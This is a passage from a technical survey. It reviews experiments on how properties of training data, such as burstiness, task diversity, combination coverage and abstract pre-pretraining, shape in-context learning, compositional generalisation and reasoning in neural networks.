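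They first varied burstiness, the tendency of an item to occur in clusters. The name Raskolnikov, for example, appears hundreds of times in one novel and almost never elsewhere. In a bursty sequence, the character in the ninth image appeared three times among the first eight images. A second character also appeared three times, so the model couldn't succeed by choosing the most common label. The remaining sequences were random. As the share of bursty sequences rose, models got better at the in-context test and worse at the in-weights test.

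Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, with 90% of sequences bursty, made each character rarer and again improved in-context learning but weakened memory. Rotating and flipping the images to make 12,800 classes improved in-context learning further. Neither burstiness nor a large number of classes was enough without the other. Giving each character several possible labels, with only one in use within any sequence, also helped. So did using 20 different drawings of each character instead of one, which surprised the researchers because it made the task harder. The variation hampered memorising more than it hampered looking back through the prompt.

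No model in these experiments was good at both tests, although large language models have both abilities. Chan and colleagues suspected that this was because every character was equally common. They switched to a Zipfian distribution, in which the frequency of the r-th most common item is proportional to 1/r^z. At z = 1, the ten most common of 12,800 classes make up about 29% of the data. Models trained on this mixture memorised those ten and still did well on the in-context test. At z = 3, three classes make up 97% of the data, and in-context learning disappeared. Word frequencies in natural languages have an exponent of about 1, though Chan and colleagues warn that the best value may differ under other training conditions. The in-context score compared only the model's probabilities for 0 and 1. When the models trained at z = 1 could choose from all the labels, they did worse, because they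 often picked one that wasn't in the prompt.

Finally, the researchers replaced the transformer with recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a summary forward. They tried two types, at two depths, with 15 training settings for each combination. None beat chance on the in-context test. The networks were only roughly matched to the transformer in size. The 12-layer LSTM, one of the two types, had about a quarter fewer parameters than the 12-layer transformer.

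The researchers set burstiness and the number of classes before any test, so this version of the match hypothesis is not circular. The training data and the test match in the computation they favour. Looking back through the prompt helps a model predict clustered sequences, and unfamiliar characters require it. But the recurrent networks had the same data and failed, so the match only helps an architecture that can use it. Chan and colleagues also didn't test whether a much larger transformer would succeed without the clusters. Their results support the weak form of the hypothesis but don't settle the strong form.

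### A limited list of regression rules

With images, nobody knows exactly what an ideal learner would do. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, chose a task for which they could calculate it. A rule w is a list of eight numbers. Each example pairs a list x of eight random numbers with an answer

y = w·x + noise,

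where w·x means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The transformer saw up to 16 examples that shared the same w, and predicted each y from its x and the examples before it.

The researchers drew M rules at random before training, and every training sequence used one of them with new inputs and new noise. M therefore measures task diversity separately from the amount of data, which was 128 million sequences in the standard run. The researchers compared the transformer with two reference predictors.

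One predictor knows the M training rules and considers nothing else. It estimates w as a weighted average of them, in which rule i has a weight proportional to

exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²).

Eᵢ is the rule's total squared error on the examples so far, and σ² is the variance of the noise, here 0.25. A rule whose total squared error is 1 higher than another's gets about a seventh of that rule's weight. No predictor can have a lower pretraining loss than this one. But on a new rule, it can only blend the listed rules that fit best.

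The other predictor assumes that w could be any list of numbers from a bell curve. Its estimate is

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where X holds the earlier inputs, y the earlier answers, and I is the identity matrix. This is ridge regression, an ordinary least-squares fit with a pull towards zero, and it is the best possible method for new rules.

With up to about 64 training rules, the transformer behaved like the predictor limited to the training rules. It did very well on those rules and badly on new ones. With more rules, it moved towards ridge regression, and with 32,768 it matched ridge regression even on new rules halfway between two training rules.

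The researchers then gave the transformer more sequences for the same M rules, either by enlarging the batches or by training for longer. When M was below a threshold, the extra data made the model specialise in those rules. Above the threshold, it brought the model closer to ridge regression and made it better at rules it had never seen. The threshold was between 16,384 and 32,768 rules for their standard eight-layer model and between 2,048 and 4,096 for a smaller four-layer one. Extending the smaller model's training to two million steps did not change its threshold.

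Below the threshold, more data without more diversity lowered the pretraining loss but hurt performance on new tasks. Above it, the transformer solved new tasks because it had not reached the lowest possible pretraining loss, which is achieved by the predictor restricted to the listed tasks. These results undermine the common assumption that, on a fixed corpus, a lower loss always means a more capable model. They don't refute the narrow reading of the loss-sufficiency claim, because testing it requires a comparison at equal loss.

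When the researchers raised the length of w from 8 to 16 and then 32, the threshold only doubled each time, to roughly 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶, while the space of possible rules grew exponentially, so the training rules didn't have to come close to covering that space. Larger models did not need less diversity. Making the small transformer wider or deeper raised its threshold, and widening the standard one had no effect.

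The number of training rules also doesn't measure how far apart they are. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) treats rules as points on a sphere, draws the training rules from a cap around one pole and tests on rules near the opposite pole. Transformers began to solve the distant rules once the cap extended to about 120 degrees from its pole (90 degrees would cover half the sphere). This angle was about the same regardless of the sphere's dimension. The result fits Letey and colleagues' finding that the position of the pretraining tasks matters as well as their number.

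Training tasks can also differ in the kind of function to be learned. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which training on a mixture of linear, quadratic and other functions shortened the long plateau that often precedes in-context learning, compared with training on each kind alone. The benefit of diversity also depends on the learner. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) reports that more task diversity helped a kernel learner on unseen tasks but made it less accurate on its training tasks. A learner that could construct its own features gained mainly on unseen tasks.

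### Whether the ability lasts

Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained for up to 50 million steps, using only bursty sequences, so the model could always find the answer in the prompt. In-context learning appeared, peaked and then faded while the training loss kept falling, so a developer could not have detected the decline from the loss alone.

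Changing the data could delay the loss of in-context learning. The researchers compared two datasets of 256,000 image-label pairs, one with 12,800 classes of 20 images and the other with 1,600 classes of 160. In-context learning reached a higher peak and declined more slowly with more classes. A Zipfian distribution with an exponent of 1 delayed the peak and made the decline gradual, but with an exponent of 2 in-context learning never appeared. Deeper models did not reliably keep the ability for longer. A penalty on large weights prevented the decline over the periods tested, but left the models with almost no memorised knowledge.

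The fading raises doubts about the task-diversity threshold, which might only mark the point where memorising takes longer than anyone has trained. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, argue for something close to this. They studied regression, image-style classification and a task in which a model sees balls drawn from one of many urns and predicts the next colour. In all three, transformers moved between a memorising predictor and a generalising one, as in the regression experiments. Wurgaft and colleagues describe the log-odds in favour of memorising after N training steps as

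γ · N^(1−a) · ΔL − ΔK.

ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks, and ΔK represents its extra complexity, since it has to store every task. The constants γ and a come from fitting the formula to trained models. Early in training, N is small, ΔK dominates, and the model generalises. Later the term in ΔL can overtake it. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the time of the switch:

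N* = (ΔK / (γ · ΔL))^(1/(1−a)).

If a were 0.5, doubling ΔK would quadruple the time. Adding tasks raises ΔK and shrinks ΔL, because a long enough list of tasks is nearly as good as knowing the whole distribution. The formula has three fitted constants, one of them inside ΔK, and closely reproduced the transformers' predictions, with an average R² of 0.97 for regression.

Wurgaft and colleagues therefore dispute the claim that, above a certain diversity, longer training only improves generalisation. They observed a slow drift towards memorising even at high diversity, but the runs they cite used the urn task, so the original claim may still hold for regression. They also accept that the switch to memorising could never happen if the memorising and generalising predictors become similar enough.

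Later work suggests that the threshold is real but doesn't settle the matter. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) used Markov chains, in which each symbol depends on the one before. With more than about 256 chains, the transformer could memorise only some of them. Extrapolating a straight line through the results suggests that it would memorise none beyond about 5,000, and an estimate from how long memorising takes gave a similar number. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) also found the two regimes in a simplified system, where test loss rises during training when diversity is low and falls steadily when it is high.

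### How the two solutions compete

The same training data can support in-context learning at one stage and remove it later because two solutions share a network. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, traced this in a two-layer transformer with only two labelled images in each prompt. They swapped the two labels to test whether the model relied on the prompt or on what it had learned in training. Early in training, it used the swapped labels. Later, it gave the label it had learned for the character if that label appeared somewhere in the prompt. Without that label in the prompt, its accuracy barely exceeded chance, so the hybrid strategy that replaced in-context learning relied on both memory and the prompt.

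The hybrid reused the second layer of the earlier solution, while the first layer changed its function. Because of this sharing, in-context learning appeared faster on data that also allowed the hybrid. When the researchers reshuffled the labels in every sequence, so that only in-context learning could work, the network got stuck on a plateau and learned slowly. A simple measure of how well data match the target skill would rank the reshuffled data higher, since it requires exactly that skill, and would wrongly predict faster learning.

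Singh and colleagues also made in-context learning persist by including in the prompt the exact image that the model had to label. Otherwise, in-context learning has to match two different drawings of the same character, which makes it slightly less reliable than a fixed association. The change removed this disadvantage, and it also worked in a 12-layer model for as long as they trained it.

Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, derived how the data affect this competition. They considered a two-layer transformer that must complete a pair of tokens. It can memorise each token's usual partner, or it can form an induction head, a circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. Once the network has memorised the usual partners, the training signal for the induction head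 shrinks to a fraction

r + (1 − r) · v

of its former size. Here r is the share of queries that involve rare tokens, which the network can't memorise, and v is how often a common token has an unusual partner. With r = v = 0.1, the induction head receives 19% of the signal it would otherwise get. If both are zero it receives almost nothing, because memory already answers every question.

Burstiness has the opposite effect. If the relevant pair appears b times in a long prompt, the signal is about b times as strong. These two results account for three of the effects that Chan and colleagues found by experiment: rare classes, multiple labels and clusters. They also fit the two-layer image experiments, where in-context learning never appeared if the hybrid had fully formed first.

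The derivation relies on the strong assumptions that the transformer has only attention layers, common tokens are interchangeable, and rare tokens never recur. Musat and colleagues prove that a network whose weights start in a certain simple form will keep that form, but their evidence that ordinary networks approach it comes from experiments. In one, they restricted training to four directions in weight space, three for the induction head and one for memory, and learning followed nearly the same course as in the full network.

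Model size affects this competition in more than one way. In the 2023 experiments by Singh and colleagues, a wider internal representation made in-context learning last longer, apparently by giving the two solutions more room. Wurgaft and colleagues instead widened the feed-forward layers, which earlier research links to stored facts, and their models memorised more. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that models acquired abilities abruptly, when they learned which parts of the input to attend to, and that the timing varied with the random starting weights. Larger models learned these patterns earlier and from more of the starting points. A small model may therefore fail to learn a circuit in a given run, even when the data favour it.

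### From small models to web text

These experiments identify causes unusually well, because the researchers chose every property of the data and changed one at a time. Applying the results to language models requires a further argument. Chan and colleagues argue that text has the properties that produced in-context learning in their transformers, since words come in clusters, most are rare, and many have several meanings. Singh and colleagues suggested in 2023 that the same properties might explain why nobody had yet documented in-context learning fading in large language models.

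The resemblance between natural text and the synthetic training data is weaker evidence than an intervention on natural text would be. A language model predicts every token in a document, whereas Chan's transformers predicted one label per sequence. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that tasks in a corpus are hard to count, so the regression threshold can't be converted into a figure for web text. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would remove the clusters from a large corpus while keeping its word frequencies, and then train a language model on the result.

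Some experiments have moved closer to natural language. In 2023, Singh and colleagues replaced the images with token representations from LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta, but kept the sequences as lists of items and labels. In-context learning still faded whenever it appeared. *Contrast Matters* (2026) extends burstiness to real language tasks by fine-tuning models on prompts whose examples are more or less similar to the question. Similarity by itself could teach a model to copy labels indiscriminately. Contrast among the examples within a prompt separated in-context learning from copying, and burstiness alone doesn't capture that contrast.

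Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, come closest to an experiment on training documents. They gave 17 language models prompts in which copying a nearby example led to one answer and applying the rule led to another. About a third of the models preferred the copied answer, and most of the others preferred the one that followed the rule. In matched training runs, synthetic documents that defined word endings and then asked about them moved models towards following the rule. Exercises built from rewritten real documents improved a different skill, handling prompts that give familiar labels new meanings.

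## Experiments on new combinations and on longer reasoning

A task can be new to a model even when every part of it is familiar. Suppose a network learns to name colours and shapes from pictures of red squares and blue circles, and then has to describe a red circle. It has seen red things and circles, but never the two together. Researchers call success on such cases compositional generalisation. Just 100 adjectives and 1,000 nouns make 100,000 pairs, so no corpus will contain every combination. The match hypothesis implies that success depends on combination coverage, the share of possible combinations that appears in training. Someone who puts more weight on scale would expect extra examples or a larger network to be enough.

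### A grid of colours and shapes

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, built image sets that let them vary the share of combinations covered and the number of images separately. Each image had two labelled properties, such as colour and shape, with n possible values each, giving n² combinations. Every value appeared in exactly k training combinations, so training covered k/n of all combinations, and the researchers tested the network on the rest. With four colours, four shapes and k = 2, the network trained on eight combinations and was tested on the other eight. The images also differed in unlabelled ways, such as position and rotation, so the researchers could add images without changing n or k.

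They trained ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, from scratch and made the test as easy as they could, for example by picking the version of each network that scored best on the test itself. With n = 3 and k = 2, accuracy was close to 100% on familiar combinations. On unseen ones it dropped by 27 to 95% for some properties, though in every image set at least one property lost only 3 to 17%. Accuracy on handwritten digits dropped by about 78% when a digit appeared in an unfamiliar colour.

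Two changes to the data helped. The first was raising n, with k set to n − 1 and the number of images held constant. This rules out the number of images as the explanation, but coverage rose along with the number of values, from 67% at n = 3 to 90% at n = 10. The second was raising k with n fixed, which rules out the number of values. Together, the comparisons suggest that coverage explains the improvement.

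The researchers tested quantity directly by raising the number of images from 7,500 to 30,000 for two of the image sets, and to as many as 120,000 for two others. Accuracy still dropped by 60 to 80% on unseen combinations. This result is less convincing than it looks because the test used n = 3 and k = 1, so each colour occurred with only one shape. If red objects are always squares, a network can identify the shape from the colour alone, and more red squares will not expose the mistake. The test shows that more examples can't resolve an ambiguity in the data, but not how much they would help at k = 2, where the data do distinguish colour from shape.

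### Why a few combinations can be enough

Uselis and colleagues also examined the vectors of numbers that the networks computed for each image. In some networks these vectors were close to additive, meaning that the vector for a red circle was roughly a "red" vector plus a "circle" vector:

u(red, circle) = u(red) + u(circle)

If this holds exactly, a combination that never appeared in training follows from three that did:

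u(red, circle) = u(red, square) + u(blue, circle) − u(blue, square)

Uselis and colleagues proved that with additive vectors, two combinations per value are enough for a linear classifier to get every unseen combination right, however large n is. The proof assumes that the vectors for all the values together span 2n − 1 dimensions. For ten colours and ten shapes, 20 of the 100 combinations would then be enough, provided they are all connected by shared colours or shapes. If five of the colours occur only with five of the shapes, and the other five colours only with the other five shapes, no chain of additions and subtractions leads from one group to the other.

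The proof describes the benefit of additive vectors, but these networks acquired them only after seeing most of the combinations. When training covered less than about 10% of the grid, the networks' vectors didn't reliably contain the colour and shape. Between 25% and 75%, a new classifier trained on every combination could read both properties off the vectors perfectly, but the original networks got only 60 to 80% of unseen combinations right. Strongly additive vectors, and accuracy above 90% on most of the image sets, appeared only when coverage exceeded about 75%. Networks pretrained on large image collections did better than those trained from scratch, but they also improved with coverage.

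### The case for scale

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion. In their main experiments each task is a function assembled from a library of M modules, with at most K in use at a time:

f(x) = Ω · ReLU(Σ zₖΘₖx)

Θₖ is the weight matrix of module k, and zₖ is its strength, from 0.5 to 1 in steps of 0.1. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and Ω is an output layer that all tasks share. Combining up to three modules from a library of 16 gives roughly 125,000 tasks. A plain feed-forward network received the input x and a description of the task, and had to produce f(x). The researchers withheld some tasks and tested the network on them.

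Performance on the withheld tasks improved with more training tasks. The number needed for near-perfect performance rose more slowly than the number of possible tasks, and in some runs the researchers withheld between 99% and 99.9% of them. Given enough training tasks, larger networks also did consistently better, even though they have more room to memorise. (In the regression experiments of Raventós and colleagues, larger transformers did not need less diversity.) Results were similar whether the description listed the modules, put them into words or consisted of worked examples, though some descriptions required a larger network.

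Redhardt and colleagues offer an explanation. They prove that a feed-forward network can approximate every task in such a family to within an error ε using a number of neurons on the order of

1/√ε + M.

Doubling the library therefore at most doubles the number of neurons required. A network that memorised each task separately would need capacity that grows like M^K, so for a large library the general solution needs far less capacity. The proof shows only that this solution exists, and they acknowledge that it is an open question whether gradient descent is bound to find it.

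Their result also depends on two conditions: every module has to appear in training, and the modules have to be connected, so that no group of them occurs only in isolation from the rest. Otherwise two different libraries can produce identical training data but disagree about the missing combinations, and no learner of any size could tell which is right. When the researchers broke either condition, performance fell. It also fell when they made a few modules rare, but not when they made a few more common than the rest. The revised paper has a more cautious title too, adding "can" to the July 2025 version's *Scale leads to compositional generalization*. The quantity test of Uselis and colleagues, with one shape per colour, breaks the connection condition completely.

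Redhardt and colleagues scaled the data by increasing the number of distinct tasks, with fresh inputs throughout. That counts as task diversity in this dispute, so the two papers agree about data more than their titles suggest. The real evidence for scale is that larger networks helped, but only when the data already covered the modules adequately.

The two studies differ on how much coverage is enough, since one needed about 75% and the other sometimes 1% or less. This may be partly because a percentage is a poor measure of coverage. A tenth of a percent of a million tasks is a thousand tasks, and each module can appear in many of them, whereas 20% of a ten-by-ten grid is two combinations per value. The networks of Redhardt and colleagues also received a description of the task, while an image classifier has to infer the properties from pixels.

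*Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) illustrates why the percentage of combinations seen in training is not enough to predict generalisation. A simulated robot learned commands made of a verb, an adjective and a noun, always practising a third of the possible combinations. With 6 verbs, 6 adjectives and 5 nouns, it carried out 85.1% of the commands it had not practised. With 4 verbs, 4 adjectives and 3 nouns, it carried out 29%. The smaller vocabulary reduced the number of practised commands from 60 to 16, and each verb appeared in about 4 of them instead of 10. The experiment can't show how much of the drop came from fewer partners per word and how much from less practice overall.

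### Language models up to 540 billion parameters

Researchers had already asked whether larger language models would overcome the problem. *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (Qiu, Shaw and colleagues, 2022) tested two families of Google models, T5 (60 million to 11 billion parameters) and PaLM (8 to 540 billion). Semantic parsing means translating a sentence into a formal command or query. The tests required models to combine familiar pieces in new ways, or to produce longer outputs than those in training.

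The effect of size depended on how the researchers adapted the models to the task. With fine-tuning, which further trains all the model's weights on the new task, larger models usually did no better than smaller ones and sometimes did worse. With in-context learning, larger models did better, but even the largest usually scored below much smaller fine-tuned ones. Prompt tuning, which trains a few extra input vectors without changing the model's weights, benefited more from size than fine-tuning did and sometimes scored higher.

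The errors point to a possible reason, which is that larger fine-tuned models were more likely to stick to the combinations in the fine-tuning data. When asked to schedule a "Tuesday morning meeting with my team", the smallest fine-tuned T5 correctly looked up the team's members. The largest made "Team Meeting" the title of the event, which kept the whole output within the familiar vocabulary of calendar commands. On another test, in 72% of its errors, the largest model replaced the right sequence of three symbols with one that was more common in the fine-tuning data. Qiu and colleagues did not see this tendency increase with model size when they used the other two methods.

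The choice of examples in the prompt could matter more than any change in model size. On requests that combined two domains, such as calendars and company structure, the 540-billion-parameter PaLM scored 1.4% when a neural similarity measure picked the examples and 9.5% when an older word-matching method did. Examples that shared pieces with the correct output raised the score to 43.5%. This last method is impractical because it requires knowing the answer, but the result shows that the same weights could produce many of the combinations once the prompt contained the right pieces.

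More data also helped. On CFQ, a set of questions paired with database queries, cutting the training examples from about 90,000 to 1,000 lowered accuracy for every model and method, even though the smaller set still contained nearly all the individual symbols. *-CFQ* (2020), an earlier study on extended versions of the same data, found that new combinations remained hard at every training set size, but that errors kept falling as the set grew. A larger random sample of sentences also contains more combinations, so neither result isolates the effect of quantity.

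Qiu and colleagues ran each test only once, on models that are now several generations old. Their comparison is still a reason not to infer the effect of scale from fine-tuned models alone, which is relevant to a more recent dispute about reasoning.

### Reasoning on strings of letters

Language models often do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps before the answer, a technique called chain-of-thought reasoning. This is also composition, because a long solution is a sequence of shorter operations. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue for a strong form of the match hypothesis. They claim that chain-of-thought reasoning works only on problems close to the training data, and that its success depends on the distance between training and test data "rather than … model architecture or scale".

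They support it with a bound:

R(test) ≤ R̂(train) + 2B · Δ + B · √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

R(test) is the expected loss on the test distribution, R̂(train) the average loss on n training examples, B the largest possible loss and δ the allowed probability that the bound fails. Δ is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of cases. Ben-David and colleagues rejected essentially this distance as too crude, and the bound is as loose as theirs. For test problems of a kind absent from training, Δ is 1, so the limit is at least 2B, twice the largest possible loss. Even a high upper limit on loss doesn't show that a model will fail. The last term is correct only for a model chosen before the sample is drawn. A model that memorised its training examples would have R̂(train) = 0 and could still fail on new cases from the same distribution,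 where Δ = 0.

A second theorem is meant to give a threshold of novelty beyond which accuracy decays exponentially. But it assumes that each unfamiliar element multiplies the chance of success by a constant below one, which already implies exponential decay, and the threshold in the proof is never above zero. The case therefore depends on the experiments.

Zhao and colleagues trained small language models from scratch to apply two operations to strings of letters. F1 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and F2 moves the first letter to the end. Told to apply F1 and then F2 to APPL, a model should write NCCY as its intermediate step and CCYN as its answer.

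The models were right 100% of the time on familiar sequences of operations. After training on F1-F1, F1-F2 and F2-F1, they produced a fully correct solution to F2-F2 in 0.01% of cases. They always wrote the intermediate step correctly but almost always got the final answer wrong. When models trained only on F1-F2 were tested on F2-F1, their intermediate steps were always wrong, but their final answers were always right because the order of these two operations doesn't affect the result. A model quickly learned the missing type when it made up only about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data.

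Changes in length and format had similar effects. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, often by adding or dropping letters to get back to four. Models trained on problems with one number of steps failed on problems that needed a different number. Inserting, deleting or replacing symbols in the question also lowered accuracy, and insertions lowered it most.

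### From small models to large ones

Zhao and colleagues repeated these tests on models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters and found similar failures throughout. They found similar trends when they fine-tuned the existing models LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B on the same kind of data. This is good evidence that more parameters don't fix the problem on this dataset, but much weaker evidence about large language models in general, because the dataset stayed narrow while the models grew.

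Training on three of the four possible pairs of operations gives 75% coverage, but the pairs combine only two operations. The transformers of Raventós and colleagues also failed on new rules until their training included enough different ones. Results from a model that has practised two operations may therefore not apply to one that has practised thousands in many arrangements. Few defenders of scale claim that parameters alone are sufficient, and Branwen also thought varied data was necessary. In an additional test with string reversal in place of F1, the models solved 7 to 9% of the new repeated pairs, which is still poor, but each training set again contained only two operations.

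The two larger models were trained on varied text first, but the researchers then fine-tuned them on a narrow dataset, so their results may not answer this objection. Qiu and colleagues found flat or falling curves when they fine-tuned models in this way, and rising ones when they posed the same task through a prompt. The failures on length may also come from how the models encode position. Zhao and colleagues cite work in which transformers handled longer sums after a change of architecture that suited their position encoding to arithmetic. They also acknowledge that letter strings may not capture the richness of natural language, and that nobody can measure Δ for commercial models whose training data is secret.

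### Problems of controlled depth

A synthetic task with more variety gave a different result. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, generated arithmetic word problems from graphs that specify which quantity depends on which. A problem's depth is its number of operations, and the same graph can become a story about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. They pretrained models of 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. They counted a solution as correct only if every step and the answer were right.

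They then applied reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each problem several times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. To separate new ability from greater reliability, they measured how often at least one of 128 attempts succeeded. On problems of 2 to 10 operations, first attempts succeeded more often, but this rate didn't improve. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the pretrained models could occasionally solve, raised the rate both on problems of that length and on problems with 15 to 20, by up to 42%. Neither training stage had included problems with 15 to 20 operations, so these models did generalise to longer reasoning. Reinforcement learning on problems far too hard for them brought no such gain, presumably because there were no successful attempts to reinforce.

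Another experiment measured how much earlier exposure this requires. All the models were pretrained on one kind of story at every depth from 2 to 20 operations. A second kind appeared only in problems with two operations, and the researchers varied its share of the data. All the models then went through the same reinforcement learning, which used both kinds of story equally at all depths. The models failed to transfer their skill to the second kind of story when its share was 0% or 0.1%, but at 1% they could solve even its problems with 20 operations. Their solutions to the harder problems often differed in structure from those in the first kind of story, which suggests that they were not just copying a template.

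The 1% threshold can't be treated as a general rule. It comes from models of a single size, and Huang and colleagues found that larger models learn much rarer tasks, so a larger model might need less exposure. One percent of this corpus is also still about 100 million tokens, if the share is measured in tokens.

The best-known figure from the study concerns mid-training, a stage of ordinary next-token training on narrower data between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues compared different ways of dividing a fixed compute budget between the two later stages, and converted reinforcement learning into an equivalent number of training tokens:

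T = (5/3) · N · r · L

N is the number of problems, r is the number of attempts at each (6) and L is the length of each attempt (2,048 tokens), so one problem takes about as much compute as 20,000 tokens of mid-training. Mid-training and reinforcement learning both used problems with 11 to 14 operations. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%. Giving most of the compute budget to reinforcement learning worked best on these longer problems, while giving it a smaller share produced the best first-attempt results on problems with 11 to 14 operations.

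Both stages drew on the same range of problems, so deeper examples can't explain the 10.8% gain. It came from using some of the compute for worked solutions instead of trial and error. This is a result about training methods and doesn't support either side of the dispute over structure and scale. The experiment on exposure is more relevant because it changed only the mixture and kept the model and corpus size the same.

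### Which results separate structure from quantity

The comparisons differ in what the researchers held fixed, and this limits what each can support.

| Comparison | What changed | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Uselis and colleagues, rising n | coverage and number of values, with the number of images fixed | variety matters apart from quantity |
| Uselis and colleagues, more images | quantity, with one shape per colour | repetition can't resolve an ambiguity |
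| Redhardt and colleagues, module support | which modules occur together | arrangement matters apart from size |
| Qiu and colleagues, model size | parameters and method of adaptation | the benefit of size depends on the method |
| Zhao and colleagues, new pairs, lengths and formats | the test, and in some runs the model | failure outside a narrow training range |
| Zhang and colleagues, exposure | the mixture, with model and corpus size fixed | later training needs some earlier coverage |

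The strongest evidence for structure comes from the image grids with a fixed number of images, the disconnected modules and the exposure experiment. When two answers fit the training data equally well, as with disconnected modules, extra parameters can't help, and the strong form of the match hypothesis is true. In other cases it remains unproven. Zhang and colleagues did not vary model size. Uselis and colleagues reported no benefit from switching to a transformer, but did not test whether much larger networks need less coverage. Redhardt and colleagues varied size and found that larger models did better. None of these experiments compared models at equal pretraining loss, so they test the match hypothesis against scale but do not test the loss-sufficiency claim.

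## Training first on abstract data that shares structure but not content with language

Shared computation, the fourth meaning of "match", is hard to isolate because a corpus that requires the right procedure usually also has the right subject matter. Computer code, for example, has nested brackets but also English comments. Strings of brackets generated by a short program share no words or facts with English, so if a model learns English faster after training on them, overlapping content can't be the reason.

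A network trains briefly on abstract data, then begins ordinary pretraining on text with the weights it has learned instead of random ones. Researchers call this extra stage pre-pretraining.

### Nested and crossing brackets

In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) proposed two features that make a formal language (a set of strings that follow a precise rule) useful to train on before natural language. It should have hierarchical structure, as English does when one clause sits inside another, and a transformer should be able to learn its rule well enough to apply it to longer strings than it saw in training. To judge the second feature in advance, they used C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting. For every formal language that C-RASP can define, some transformer can recognise it, and earlier work suggests that transformers extend the rules of these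 languages to longer strings more reliably than rules C-RASP cannot define.

They compared four languages. 1-Dyck consists of balanced brackets of one type, and k-Dyck consists of properly nested brackets of k types, here 64. In k-Shuffle Dyck, every bracket must still close, but pairs may cross. The fourth, ww, consists of any string followed by a copy of itself. C-RASP can't define k-Dyck because closing the brackets correctly requires remembering the exact order in which they opened. Storing that order for 1,000 opening brackets of 64 types takes 6,000 bits. If pairs may cross, a count of the open brackets of each type is enough, which takes at most about 640 bits.

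The main experiments used a model with 160 million parameters and about 0.66 billion tokens of C4. The table gives the change in loss relative to a model with no first stage, whose loss was 3.780 nats. It also gives accuracy on BLiMP, a grammar test in which a model should, for example, assign a higher probability to "Only Bill would ever complain" than to "Even Bill would ever complain".

| First stage | Example | Hierarchical | In C-RASP | Change in loss | BLiMP |
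|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | 0 | 71.0% |
| 1-Dyck | ((())) | yes | yes | −0.020 | 71.7% |
| k-Dyck | ([{}]) | yes | no | −0.037 | 71.9% |
| k-Shuffle Dyck | ([{])} | yes | yes | −0.039 | 71.8% |
| ww | 123123 | no | no | +0.012 | 71.4% |
| Random integers | | no | | +0.018 | 71.2% |
| Random binary | | no | | +0.030 | 71.2% |
| More C4 text | | | | −0.026 | 71.0% |

Training first on any of the three bracket languages lowered the loss, while training first on copying or random strings did not. k-Shuffle Dyck was the most efficient, needing 500 training steps, or about 33 million tokens, compared with 1,000 steps for k-Dyck. Longer training on brackets eventually hurt performance.

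However, the last row of the table shows that a first stage of ordinary text gave two thirds of the best language's gain, even though it added nothing that the model would not get later anyway. The learning rate warmed up again at the start of the second stage, so part of the benefit may come from splitting training in two. The remaining advantage of brackets over text is 0.013 nats, slightly less than the uncertainty reported for each loss. The grammar scores are also weak evidence, since even copying and random strings scored slightly above the baseline.

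The bracket rule itself mattered. Hu and colleagues generated strings with the same frequencies of single tokens, pairs or triples as k-Shuffle Dyck, but without its rule. None worked as well as k-Shuffle Dyck, though they got better as they matched longer patterns. In a larger test, a one-billion-parameter model trained first on brackets needed 1.10 billion tokens, brackets included, to reach the loss that ordinary training reached after 1.63 billion, a reduction of 33%.

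### Sorting, copying and removing duplicates

If nesting were the essential ingredient, abstract data without it should be less useful. Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, tried a wider range. Besides brackets, their generators produced lists to copy, reverse or sort, lists from which to remove duplicates or a chosen item, pairs of lists to merge, a simulated stack memory, and a simple cellular automaton. (A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells that all update at once according to a rule about their neighbours.)

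They first used tiny two-layer transformers to test which skills each kind of data improved. One task listed 30 pairs of symbols and asked for the partner of one of them. Accuracy was 11% when training started from random weights and 98% when the model had first been trained on four types of nested brackets. Crossing brackets, the best choice for English in the earlier study, gave between 7% and 19%. Training first on merging lists raised accuracy on multiplication from 43% to 64%, in a somewhat larger network, but cut accuracy on sorting from 83% to 17%. Whether abstract data helps or hurts therefore depends on how well it suits the task.

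The next models had 124 million parameters and trained on English, code or school-style mathematics. The token embeddings, the vectors that represent individual tokens, were reinitialised for the second stage because the two vocabularies shared no tokens. Merging lists, sorting and removing duplicates, none of which involves nesting, had done best in smaller tests. With 2.1 million tokens of such data, a model matched the baseline's loss on C4 using 55% of the text, and on code using 67%. For mathematics, 10.4 million abstract tokens reduced the amount needed to 86%.

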